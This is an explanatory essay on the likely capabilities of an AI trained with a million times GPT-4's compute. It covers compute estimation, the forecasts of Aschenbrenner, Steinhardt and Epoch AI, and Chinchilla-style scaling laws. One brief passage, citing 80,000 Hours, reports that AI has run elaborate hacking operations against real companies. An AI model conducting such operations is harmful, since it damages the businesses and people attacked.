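# AI trained with a million times GPT-4's compute: what is known and unknown about its capabilities

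## GPT-4's training compute and what a million times more means

GPT-4 is a large language model that OpenAI released in March 2023. OpenAI has never published how much computation it used to train the model. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that keeps public databases of AI models, estimates that training took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, or 21 followed by 24 zeros. A million times that is roughly 2 × 10³¹. Nobody has trained a model with anywhere near that much computation, and researchers disagree about what such a model could do.

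### Training, loss and scaling laws

A language model is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets these numbers. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest phase, a computer uses the model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a stretch of text, compares the prediction with the actual next token, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Later phases, together called post-training, turn the resulting text predictor into an assistant, or train it by trial and error on tasks whose answers a program can check.

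Loss is the average prediction error per token, so lower is better. It cannot fall to zero because text is partly unpredictable. For example, no amount of compute would let a model predict with certainty which of four sensible adjectives an author chose. The loss above this unavoidable minimum is called the reducible loss, and bigger models and more data can remove it.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives loss as a function of model size, data and compute. Researchers train a family of small models, plot the losses, and extend the curve to sizes they have not tried. Some of these forecasts are published before the result is known. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) gave, at the start of the group's largest run, the score expected on Paloma, a standard test of how well a model predicts text, once pretraining finished on December 1.

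Most people want to know about downstream capability rather than loss, such as whether the model can repair a program or draft a contract that a lawyer would approve. Loss and capability tend to improve together, but a precise forecast of loss does not give a precise forecast of capability. Much of the argument about very large training runs is about what a given loss implies for capability.

### Counting the operations

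The unit of training compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, meaning a single multiplication or addition of two numbers. (FLOP/s, with the slash, is a speed. Chip makers quote it in the way car makers quote horsepower.)

A language model's training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page for the institute's database, explains the 6. To predict one token, the computer multiplies an incoming number by each parameter and adds the product to a running total, which takes two FLOP per parameter. Working backwards from the error to find which way to adjust each parameter takes about twice as many, or four, bringing the total to about six FLOP per parameter for each token.

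GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. AI Tower's technical reference *Compute FLOPs* uses these figures to calculate GPT-3's training compute as 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP.

Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", in which each token passes through only a fraction of the parameters, so the calculation should count only that active fraction. Open Athena's model has 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active, and 18 trillion tokens of training data. Its training compute is therefore 6 × 23 billion × 18 trillion, or about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, an eighth of the estimate for GPT-4. Using the total parameter count instead would give an answer 23 times too large.

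### How outsiders estimate what laboratories do not publish

The rule needs inputs that the leading laboratories mostly keep secret. *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), a RAND Forecasting Initiative question about when someone will pass 10²⁷ FLOP, notes that the exact figure for most frontier models is often proprietary.

Little is public about how the largest models are trained, including GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman declined to discuss the model's size or architecture, but said it was the company's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs (the specialized chips that do the arithmetic). Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that it was also OpenAI's largest run. European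 law requires OpenAI to describe its training data. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the company ticked the box for "More than 10 trillion tokens", the highest of three options, which would also apply to Open Athena's far smaller run. The summary doesn't give the model's parameter count or training compute.

Outsiders estimate the training compute from the hardware. They multiply the number of chips by the length of the run and each chip's top speed, then by a utilization rate, because chips in a big cluster spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Epoch AI puts typical utilization at 30 to 50%.

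The GPT-4 figure is based on secondhand reports of the chips used and the length of the training run. The methods page uses GPT-4 as its example of a "speculative" estimate, a category whose 90% confidence interval extends to a factor of 31 in either direction. Epoch's list of large models gives the same figure the milder label "low-precision". The low end of the 90% interval is hard to believe, since it would mean that GPT-4's training run used barely twice as much compute as GPT-3's. An error of a factor of two or three would not be surprising, but it would change little here, because a factor of three is about half an order of magnitude (a factor of ten) and a factor of a million is six orders of magnitude.

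Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, is a similar case. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 246 million H100-hours. The H100 is an Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit of computing capacity. Epoch based the estimate on what was known about the previous Grok and an assumption about how far xAI scaled up from it, and it calls the company's public statements "often vague". An H100 manages about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in the 16-bit arithmetic long usual for training, so at 30 to 50% utilization, 246 million hours gives between 2.7 × 10²⁶ and 4.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch's headline figure is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The two results are compatible given the uncertainties, but even the leading digit is unreliable.

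Companies occasionally disclose how many chips they used to train a model and for how long. Microsoft said in October 2026 that it had pretrained MAI-Base-2 on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips in 38 days, according to Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026). The chips' speed is missing, but it can be estimated from an Nvidia test. In that test, 12,288 of the slightly newer GB300 chips trained a two-trillion-parameter model at a measured 1,060 trillion FLOP/s each, as the Russian-language article *Nvidia разогнала обучение ИИ-моделей до 13 эксафлопс на 12 288 ускорителях* (2026) reports. If Microsoft's chips ran about as fast, MAI-Base-2 took around 5.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, between two and three times as much as GPT-4.

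At the same speed, training Astra on 100,000 chips for 100 days would take roughly 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The duration is a guess based on what people suppose about GPT-4. Outside estimates for the largest models of 2026 go up to about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A single run would reach that figure if a laboratory used the equivalent of 200,000 H100s for three months at 40% utilization, in 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the chip's speed. No laboratory has confirmed any of these assumptions.

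A company's total computing capacity at least sets an upper limit on the compute of any training run. OpenAI has disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Running at 40% utilization for 100 days, all of these chips would perform about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. But OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute to serve users, and in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments rather than the runs that produced finished models. Training compute usually means only the final run, which is why Epoch AI can hold that GPT-5 probably used less of it than its predecessor GPT-4.5, even though OpenAI probably spent more on developing GPT-5 overall.

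When even the hardware is unknown, researchers can, as a last resort, estimate a model's training compute from its test scores. Epoch AI fits a curve of score against compute for models whose compute it knows, then uses the curve to estimate the compute behind another model's score. When it tested the method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and by a factor of more than four for one Chinese model, DeepSeek-v2. Epoch doesn't use the method on "reasoning" models, which do extra computation while answering and so score better than their training alone would suggest. Nearly every leading model since late 2024 is a reasoning model, and compute estimates have got worse as models have got bigger.

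In September 2026, more than a year after Grok 4's release, Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known training run. There have probably been larger runs whose compute isn't publicly known. Even less information is available about the newest models. Epoch tested GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on office tasks in November 2026, but none of the ten newest items on Epoch's *Our latest work* as of December 3 is an estimate of the compute used to train either model.

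### The ladder from GPT-1 to 10³¹

GPT-1, which OpenAI released in 2018, had about 117 million parameters and was trained on 100 passes over a collection of books totaling roughly a billion tokens. The rule of six gives 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Epoch AI says a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would exceed GPT-4 in scale by the same factor that GPT-4 exceeds GPT-2, which came out a year after GPT-1. That puts GPT-2 near 2 × 10²¹ FLOP.

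| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Orders of magnitude from GPT-4 | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-1 | 2018 | 7 × 10¹⁹ | −5.5 | parameters and tokens |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 × 10²¹ | −4 | Epoch AI, from a ratio |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | −1.8 | AI Tower, parameters and tokens |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 0 | Epoch AI, chips and time |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 6 × 10²⁵ | +0.5 | Epoch AI, low-precision |
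| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | +1.4 | Epoch AI, chips and time |
| Largest of 2026 | 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | +1.8 | outside estimate, chips and time |
| Million-fold run | none yet | 2 × 10³¹ | +6 | definition |

GPT-2 could write a few coherent sentences at a time, while GPT-4, trained with four orders of magnitude more compute, could pass professional exams. On these figures, training compute grew by about five and a half orders of magnitude from GPT-1 to GPT-4. A million-fold increase is six orders of magnitude, so it would roughly repeat that growth, starting from GPT-4.

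The models of late 2026 have covered a little under two of the six orders of magnitude between GPT-4 and a million-fold run. The million-fold run is still about 15,000 times larger than the largest run anyone attributes to 2026, a bigger gap than the one between GPT-2 and GPT-4. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest AI data center of December 2025 could repeat GPT-4's training more than twenty times a month. At twenty a month, a million repetitions would take it about 4,000 years.

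Any claim about the sixth order of magnitude is therefore an extrapolation, from evidence that gives out around the second.

### Raw and effective compute

The figures so far are for raw compute, the FLOP that the chips perform. If researchers find a way to reach the same loss with a tenth of the operations, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP with the new method is equivalent to a run of 10²⁸ with the old one. Effective compute accounts for such improvements by multiplying raw compute by the gain from better algorithms. That gain is measured against the algorithms of a particular year, which has to be stated for the number to mean anything.

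When training compute reaches a million times GPT-4's depends heavily on whether we count raw compute or effective compute, which includes gains from better algorithms. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the growth of raw training compute for frontier language models at 5× a year since 2020, or 0.7 orders of magnitude annually. At that pace, a millionfold increase, which is six orders of magnitude, takes about eight and a half years. If better algorithms contributed a further threefold every year, a figure chosen only for illustration, effective compute would grow 15× a year and reach a millionfold increase in about five years, more than three years sooner.

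OpenAI's methods improved between GPT-1 and GPT-4 as its training compute grew, so the table understates the growth in effective compute over those years. Another millionfold increase in raw compute, with algorithms frozen as they were in 2023, would be a smaller increase in effective compute than the one from GPT-1 to GPT-4.

### Where the views divide

Some researchers expect capabilities to keep rising with compute, as they have at every scale so far, and see no reason for the trend to stop at untested scales. Others think returns are diminishing, with each further tenfold increase in compute costing ten times as much and yielding less that anyone would pay for. Still others decline to forecast at all, arguing that a smooth loss curve over the tested range cannot be used to predict which abilities will appear four orders of magnitude beyond it.

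Part of this is temperament, but much of it depends on questions that evidence can at least narrow. One is how much compute human-level work needs. If 10²⁸ FLOP is enough, the argument about 10³¹ comes too late to matter, but even a million-fold run would fall well short if the requirement is 10³⁵. Another is whether anyone could find the chips, electricity, data and money for such a run, and in which decade, which engineers can say more about than theorists. Raw compute may also be the wrong thing to count, and someone may reach the same capabilities with far less of it.

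## The case that capabilities will keep rising with compute

Researchers who expect capabilities to keep rising extrapolate from a long record of improvement. They have no full theory of why more compute makes a model better at law or chemistry. Three sets of dated predictions, from 2023, 2024 and 2025, state this view in a form that others can check. None describes a run of 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, but all use the kind of reasoning that a forecast for such a run would need.

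### Aschenbrenner's count

Probably the best-known statement of the view that capabilities will keep rising with compute is Situational Awareness' *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of an essay Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, two months after OpenAI fired him. He finds it "strikingly plausible" that artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a system that could do the whole job of an AI researcher or engineer, will exist by 2027. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* reports that he launched a fund to invest in AGI when he published the essay, so he has a financial interest in being right.

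He counts orders of magnitude of effective compute, first backwards from GPT-4 to GPT-2 and then forwards to the end of 2027.

He starts with raw compute. On the estimates he uses, GPT-4 took 3,000 to 10,000 times as much as GPT-2, and the compute used in the biggest training runs has grown about threefold a year over the longer term. Epoch AI's estimate for frontier language models since 2020 is higher, at about fivefold a year. He thinks a further 100-fold increase is very likely by the end of 2027, and a 1,000-fold increase is plausible if someone builds a cluster costing over $100 billion.

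Algorithms have also become more efficient. On ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, the compute needed to reach a given score fell by about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year between 2012 and 2021, or a hundredfold every four years. Estimates for language models are similar but less certain. Because the leading laboratories no longer publish their methods, Aschenbrenner also looks at prices. GPT-4 cost customers about as much per token when it was released as GPT-3 did when it was released. Under the usual training recipe, a model's parameter count grows with the square root of effective compute, and its price roughly follows its parameter count. So if effective compute rises while the price stays flat, algorithms must have supplied about half of the rise, in orders of magnitude. He calls this a "very naive calculation". He forecasts that algorithms will contribute one to three orders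 of magnitude by the end of 2027, with a best guess of two.

The last source of progress is what Aschenbrenner calls "unhobbling", which means removing obvious handicaps that stop a model from using abilities it already has. A chatbot of 2024 had to answer without working through the problem first, could barely use a computer, and kept no memory of earlier conversations. He estimated that letting a model reason step by step improved its performance on mathematics problems more than a tenfold increase in compute would. METR, an organization that tests AI models, found that GPT-4's success rate on its agent tasks rose from 5% for the bare model to nearly 40% with better post-training, tools and supporting software. Aschenbrenner expected the biggest gain to come from longer thinking. GPT-4 could use hundreds of tokens productively on a problem, which he equates with a few minutes of human thought,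 and he equates millions of tokens with several months. In experiments on the board game Hex, a researcher found that 1.2 orders of magnitude more computation during play could replace one order of magnitude in training. If language models behaved the same way, using four more orders of magnitude of computation to answer a problem would help about as much as using three more in training.

He doesn't include a number for unhobbling in his total. He estimates that compute and algorithms together will add three to six orders of magnitude between GPT-4 and the end of 2027, with a best guess of five, or 100,000-fold. That guess is a little generous, because his two headline rates, each 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, add up to four orders of magnitude in four years. Reaching five requires the $100 billion cluster, which he calls plausible rather than likely.

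Five orders of magnitude of effective compute is a factor of ten short of a million-fold increase. If Aschenbrenner is right, the equivalent of a training run with a million times GPT-4's compute could arrive around 2028, even if no one performs 2 × 10³¹ operations.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* compares GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary-school pupil and GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler. Going from GPT-2 to GPT-4 took 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude more effective compute, plus the "unhobbling" that turned a text predictor into a chatbot. *Situational Awareness* argues that another increase of about the same size, plus the unhobbling that turns a chatbot into an agent, should produce a system that outperforms people with PhDs.

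Aschenbrenner thinks there is a "very real chance" that progress stalls for lack of text to train on. He also expects progress to slow after the early 2030s, because spending cannot keep multiplying once a cluster costs a trillion dollars. He sees the 2020s as a period of unusually rapid scaling, and thinks AGI may be a long way off if it does not arrive by the end of the decade.

### Steinhardt's GPT2030

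Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, made his forecast a year earlier, in *What will GPT-2030 look like* (2023). He thought that most people forecast AI by taking the best current system and adding whatever improvements feel reasonable, and that this method goes badly wrong in a fast-moving field. He proposed measuring the rate of progress and extrapolating it, adjusting for anything likely to speed it up or slow it down. He applied this approach to a hypothetical large model from 2030, which he called GPT2030.

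He expected GPT2030 to be superhuman at coding, hacking and mathematics, and better than most professional mathematicians at proving well-posed theorems. He proposed a test using five theorem statements chosen at random from the *Electronic Journal of Combinatorics*, and put 50% on GPT2030 solving more of them than the median member of the mathematics faculty at one particular university, and solving them faster.

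He took 380 words a minute as the speed of human thought, and GPT-4 was producing about 370 in April 2023. He expected GPT2030 to run at five times human speed, though it could be anywhere from half to twenty times. An operator willing to pay five times as much per operation could raise that to 125 times human speed by splitting each step of the calculation across more chips.

The compute used to train a model determines how many copies can run afterwards, because the developer can run them on the same chips. The compute that trained GPT-3 could run it for 900 billion tokens, or 3,400 years of thought at a human speed of about 500 tokens a minute. Steinhardt assumed that a 2030 model would take about 10²⁸ FLOP to train. After allowing for bigger models and a shortage of text, he estimated that the copies could do 1.8 million years of work, with a range from 400,000 to 10 million. These years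 count all 24 hours of each day, so 1.8 million of them equal almost eight million years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year. At five times human speed, the copies would finish this work in 2.4 months.

Copies of a model can also share what they learn, since they have identical parameters and an operator can average their updates. A million copies learning in parallel at human speed would gain roughly 2,500 years of experience a day.

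Steinhardt didn't expect GPT2030 to be equivalent to a fast human. It would fail at some things people find easy, still have to wait for physical experiments, and need a person to check on it after the equivalent of several working days. In machine-learning research, he pictured it running experiments and writing them up while people chose the directions and judged the results.

Steinhardt's prediction of superhuman mathematics assumed 10²⁸ FLOP of training compute, about 500 times GPT-4's. That is less than three of the six orders of magnitude in a millionfold increase.

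### Epoch AI in 2025

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) is the most cautious of the three forecasts and the closest to the data. Google DeepMind commissioned it, but the conclusions are Epoch's own. Epoch expects the training compute of the largest models to keep growing four- to fivefold a year, reaching about 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. That would be nearly 5,000 times GPT-4's compute, or 3.7 of the six orders of magnitude in a millionfold increase. Epoch describes it as 1,000 times the compute of 2025's leading models, though it is closer to 200 times Epoch's own estimate for Grok 4.

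Epoch mainly argues that once models start to make progress on a task, further scaling tends to improve them predictably. It therefore forecasts performance only on benchmarks where models have already made progress, and treats those forecasts as minimums.

For software, it projected that models would solve SWE-bench Verified, a set of small real-world bugs, in 2026, and RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks that take people about eight hours, in 2027. For mathematics, it projected that models could solve FrontierMath, whose problems go up to expert level, as early as 2027. An AI that could do that might check a mathematician's calculations and turn a proof sketch into a formal proof. For biology, it forecast that models would answer open-ended questions about laboratory protocols by 2030, and predict how small molecules bind to proteins within a few years. Its forecast for predicting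 interactions between arbitrary pairs of proteins was much less certain.

The study warns that effects in the world may lag well behind capabilities. A new drug typically takes eight years to get through trials and approval, so the drugs that regulators approve in 2030 are probably in trials already. According to the study's summary, Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030*, few if any of them will have benefited even from the AI tools of 2025. Software has no such delay, but even there Epoch predicts, as a starting point, a modest productivity gain of 10 to 20% within desk-based tasks. Of seven studies of programmers, six found improvements of 20 to 70%, and the seventh, arguably the most rigorous, found that AI slowed them down by 20%.

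Epoch also declines to predict when AI will match skilled people at every cognitive task. Nobody knows how much more scaling that would take, or whether scaling alone would be enough.

### How the forecasts stand in late 2026

| Forecaster | Prediction | Due | Late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aschenbrenner | Raw compute two orders of magnitude above GPT-4 | End of 2027 | About 1.8, on trend |
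| Aschenbrenner | Three orders of magnitude ("plausible") | End of 2027 | Needs a run 16 times larger within about a year |
| Aschenbrenner | Two orders of magnitude from algorithms | End of 2027 | Outsiders cannot check |
| Aschenbrenner | Models match PhDs on hard science questions | "Next generation or two" | Right, by early 2025 |
| Aschenbrenner | Models that think at length | 2027 | Right |
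| Aschenbrenner | The whole job of an AI researcher | 2027 | Open |
| Steinhardt | Superhuman coding, hacking and mathematics | 2030 | Close, and early |
| Steinhardt | Five times human speed | 2030 | Range too wide to test much |
| Steinhardt | 1.8 million years of work | 2030 | Compute on course |
| Steinhardt | Pooled learning across copies | 2030 | Partly |
| Epoch AI | SWE-bench solved | 2026 | No fair grade |
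| Epoch AI | RE-Bench solved | 2027 | Not due |
| Epoch AI | FrontierMath solved | 2027 at the earliest | Hardest tier solved in 2026 |
| Epoch AI | Biology protocol questions | 2030 | Not due |
| Epoch AI | A run of 10²⁹ FLOP | 2030 | On course if growth holds |

AI has progressed faster in mathematics than any of them expected. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030* reports that in October 2026 AI solved hundreds of the most important problems in the subject, many of which had been open for decades. That description is generous, partly because some of the proofs may be wrong. The results came from an unreleased OpenAI model, and The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the proofs nobody has formalized could contain errors. The results are also successes picked from an unknown number of attempts, whereas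 Steinhardt asked for a random sample. But even with large allowances for errors and selection, the October results would have astonished most mathematicians in 2023.

FrontierMath scores show a similar rise, with fewer complications. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier in September 2026. The best score was about 5% when Epoch launched that tier in July 2025.

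AI's ability to hack has also arrived early. According to 80,000 Hours, AI has found software vulnerabilities that human experts had missed for decades and has run elaborate operations against real companies.

Epoch's prediction may well have been right about coding skill, but SWE-bench can no longer be used to check it. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that OpenAI audited 138 of the problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests, which reject correct solutions. Models had also seen some of the problems in training.

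The deadline for Aschenbrenner's central prediction is a year away. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI claimed to have built an "automated research intern" that handles well-defined tasks of a few days while people set the priorities. Steinhardt expected a similar division of labour for 2030. OpenAI's target for a full automated researcher is March 2028, three months after Aschenbrenner's deadline.

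The rest of Steinhardt's predictions are harder to assess. His range for speed started at half of human speed, and GPT-4 already worked at about human speed when he wrote, so models could have become slower without proving him wrong. His estimate of the number of copies assumes a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP by 2030, and if training compute grows fivefold a year, somebody will do one around the start of 2028. Laboratories now do a version of pooled learning in reinforcement learning, where many copies attempt tasks and the trainers merge the lessons into one model. It is a bigger claim that a model could learn from a million customers at once and improve by the next morning, and Steinhardt showed only that this is arithmetically possible.

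People who have graded Aschenbrenner's whole essay tend to find that he was better on technology than on politics. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026) counts eight technical and infrastructure predictions that came true, including longer thinking by models, and eight others that failed, including a voluntary merger of laboratories and trillions of dollars from Congress. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to grade, and one as clearly wrong, which was that open-source models would fade. Readers of Harris's *How did Leo do* (2026) argued about the open-source verdict more than any other. The totals depend on how each grader divides the essay into predictions.

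### How much of this was compute?

How well these predictions support the case for compute depends on why they came true. The forecasts of compute did well because companies spent the money. The forecasts of capability also did well, but only partly because of compute.

Much of the progress since 2024 came from a change of method. According to 80,000 Hours, many people that year thought the gains from making language models bigger were slowing, just as reinforcement learning was starting to teach models to reason. By early 2025 this had produced models that won coding competitions and beat people with PhDs at answering known scientific questions. Aschenbrenner had predicted that models would think for longer, but he classed this as unhobbling, separately from his count of orders of magnitude, so it does not confirm the count. Epoch AI replies that reinforcement learning also improves with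 more compute, and that it only worked once models were big enough. Both points are fair, but they show only that compute is necessary, which is a weaker claim than that a given amount of compute produces a given amount of capability.

Epoch's own benchmark forecasts cannot separate the effect of compute from other causes of progress. According to the appendix, Epoch fitted each curve of scores against the date, with no term for training compute. A forecast that comes true therefore shows that progress per year has continued, but not why. Compute, algorithms, data and spending on researchers were all rising together, so readers can attribute the trend to whichever they already favour. In 2025 Epoch gave proving a substantial new theorem unaided as an example of a task on which scaling had not yet brought much improvement. If the October results hold up, a model did this within about a year,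 and no scaling curve predicted it.

Some more direct evidence comes from GPQA, a test of PhD-level science questions. Epoch found that training compute explains about 45% of the variation in scores between models, and that scores rose by about 14% for each order of magnitude of compute. GPT-4.5 scored about 20% higher than GPT-4o, which Epoch counts as roughly on trend. But Epoch's own low-precision estimate puts GPT-4.5's training compute only half an order of magnitude above GPT-4's. If GPT-4o used about as much compute as GPT-4, the trend implies a gain of only around 7% from the extra compute. Either something else produced the rest of the gain, or the compute estimate is too low.

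The same problem affects the older successes. Aschenbrenner emphasizes MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best score rose from about 5% to 50% in a year, after the test's creators had written that simply making models bigger would be impractical. They had also written that the field would probably need new algorithms, and the model that reached 50% did use some new techniques, such as answering each problem 64 times and taking a majority vote.

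My reading would be less charitable if the trend had failed anywhere, but none of these cases shows compute ceasing to help.

### Four more orders of magnitude

The argument that capabilities will keep rising up to a million times GPT-4's compute assumes that the pattern seen over past orders of magnitude will hold for about four more beyond the largest models of 2026. For that to happen, loss must keep falling along its fitted curve, and lower loss must keep producing abilities that people want.

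The best reason to expect capabilities to keep rising with compute is how long the trend has held. Aschenbrenner counts more than 15 orders of magnitude of effective compute over which it has been consistent, starting from the tiny models in the original scaling-law experiments. Another four orders of magnitude would be a modest extension by comparison. Anyone who expects a break also has to explain why it should come now, after so many earlier predictions of one failed.

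The figure of fifteen is less reliable than it looks, though. Researchers measure the algorithmic part of effective compute by how much less compute a new method needs to match an old result, so the line is straight partly because of how effective compute is defined. In raw compute, the GPT series and its successors cover about seven orders of magnitude, from GPT-1 to the largest run of 2026. The record is also shorter and has more gaps for useful skills than for loss.

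Epoch AI thinks training runs could use up the stock of public human-written text before 2030, after which growth in training data would have to come from images, video and model-generated text. It expects these sources to work, but the next four orders of magnitude of compute growth would then rely on different data from the last seven.

Larger training runs will test only part of this case. If Epoch's forecast for 2030 is right, the largest run by then will use 10²⁹ FLOP, and a run with a million times GPT-4's compute would still be 200 times larger.

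### Preschoolers and high-schoolers

Aschenbrenner's argument is weak where it converts orders of magnitude into school years. The orders of magnitude are estimates of a real quantity, but he applied labels like "preschooler" and "high-schooler" to models after seeing what they could do. No measurement shows that the gap between preschooler and high-schooler equals the gap between high-schooler and expert, or that either takes five orders of magnitude to cross. GPT-2's abilities didn't match a preschooler's either, since it could write a passable paragraph about the Civil War, which no preschooler can do, but could barely count to five, as many preschoolers can.

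Steinhardt shares most of Aschenbrenner's optimism but gives a reason to distrust comparing models to students. Models are shaped by internet data rather than evolution, so their strengths differ from people's. He expects that by the time a model matches people at understanding video, it will be far better than them at mathematics. If so, no single school year describes a model's abilities. The comparison also has no level for systems that outperform people with PhDs.

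Aschenbrenner concedes that the comparison is "highly imperfect" but still finds it informative. He argues more convincingly that the case does not depend on the comparison, because performance on actual tasks also follows smooth trends. OpenAI showed this for GPT-4 on coding problems across six orders of magnitude of compute, using the average logarithm of the pass rate. Aschenbrenner adds that it is usually "just a matter of finding the right log-log graph".

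This reply supports the claim that models improve steadily at things we can score, but it doesn't establish the size of the next step. A graph that someone chooses because it comes out straight is weaker evidence than one they chose beforehand, and a straight line for coding problems doesn't show what score would mean that a model can do an AI researcher's job. The job itself is a good test, since an employer can see whether a system does it. The school analogy gave a reason to think that five more orders of magnitude would be enough, and without it that estimate needs another justification.

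## The case that returns to scale are diminishing

Researchers who expect diminishing returns mostly accept the scaling laws. They point out that on the usual curves, each tenfold increase in compute costs ten times as much as the last and lowers the loss by less. They also cite OpenAI's release of a much larger model in 2025, which impressed few people.

### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, derived the most widely used scaling law. They trained more than 400 language models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted a formula to the results. People call it the Chinchilla law, after a 70-billion-parameter model that the team trained to test its advice:

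L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The formula is L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the lowest possible loss, that of an ideal predictor. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, however well the model is trained, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Because the exponents are small, doubling the parameters cuts A/N^α by only about a fifth, and doubling the data cuts B/D^β by slightly less.

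Loss also depends on how a laboratory divides its compute between parameters and data. The usual rule is about 20 tokens per parameter, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) supports a nearly constant ratio. Training compute is 6 × N × D, so under this rule it is 120 × N². A run with GPT-4's compute would then use about 408 billion parameters and 8.2 trillion tokens. (OpenAI has not published the real figures.) The size term is 406.4 / N^0.34, or 0.046. The data term, calculated the same way, is 0.100. Adding both to 1.69 gives a loss of 1.84.

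| Compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 × 10¹⁹ | 408 million | 8.2 billion | 0.480 | 0.689 | 2.86 |
| 2 × 10²⁵ (GPT-4) | 408 billion | 8.2 trillion | 0.046 | 0.100 | 1.84 |
| 2 × 10³¹ (million-fold run) | 408 trillion | 8.2 quadrillion | 0.004 | 0.014 | 1.71 |

The six orders of magnitude of compute leading up to GPT-4 lower the loss by about 1.0, and the next six lower it by about 0.13. At a millionth of GPT-4's compute, the loss is 2.86, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were guessing among 17 equally likely tokens. The equivalent number of tokens is 6.3 at GPT-4's compute, 5.5 at a million times more, and 5.4 for an ideal predictor.

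Most of that last improvement comes early. The first tenfold increase in compute beyond GPT-4 lowers the loss by 0.042, and the sixth lowers it by only 0.008. If the largest runs of 2026 used about 60 times GPT-4's compute, the formula implies that they have already achieved half of the reduction in loss that a million-fold run would bring.

The 20-to-1 rule makes little difference to this result. Taken literally, the published constants imply that about 500 tokens per parameter is optimal at 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, but using that ratio lowers the final loss by only 0.002.

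The same numbers look more favorable as ratios. Each million-fold increase in compute cuts the reducible loss about eightfold, from 1.17 to 0.15 to 0.019, so by that measure returns hardly diminish. Which description is the better guide depends on how loss relates to performance on real tasks, and the formula doesn't describe that relationship.

### How far the answer depends on the fit

The constants are less certain than their decimal places suggest. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered data on 240 of the original training runs from a published chart, reading each loss from the colour of its dot, and got different constants when they refitted the formula. The original team confirmed that the constants differed because its fitting program had stopped too early. The same fault made the error margins so narrow that they would have required about 600,000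 training runs, but the team probably had fewer than 500.

The new constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. On the same three budgets they give losses of 2.80, 1.90 and 1.82, so the loss falls by 0.90 and then by 0.08. The gain from the million-fold run looks even smaller than it did with the original constants. The new floor, E, is about 1.82, which is higher than the 1.71 that the original constants predict for that run. If the re-fit is right, no amount of compute would bring the loss down to the original forecast.

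A scaling law with a different form gives a very different answer. In *Predictable Scale*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained about 1,000 models and proposed Farseer, a law in which the benefit of extra data depends on model size. It has nine fitted constants, while Chinchilla has five. On the same three budgets, Farseer gives 0.58, 0.29 and 0.04. It measures loss in bits per character, so only the pattern of these figures, not their levels, can be compared with Chinchilla's.

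| Law | Fall over the six orders of magnitude up to GPT-4 | Fall over the next six | Later fall as a share of the earlier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinchilla, published constants | 1.02 | 0.13 | 12% |
| Chinchilla, re-fit | 0.90 | 0.08 | 9% |
| Farseer (bits per character) | 0.29 | 0.25 | 87% |

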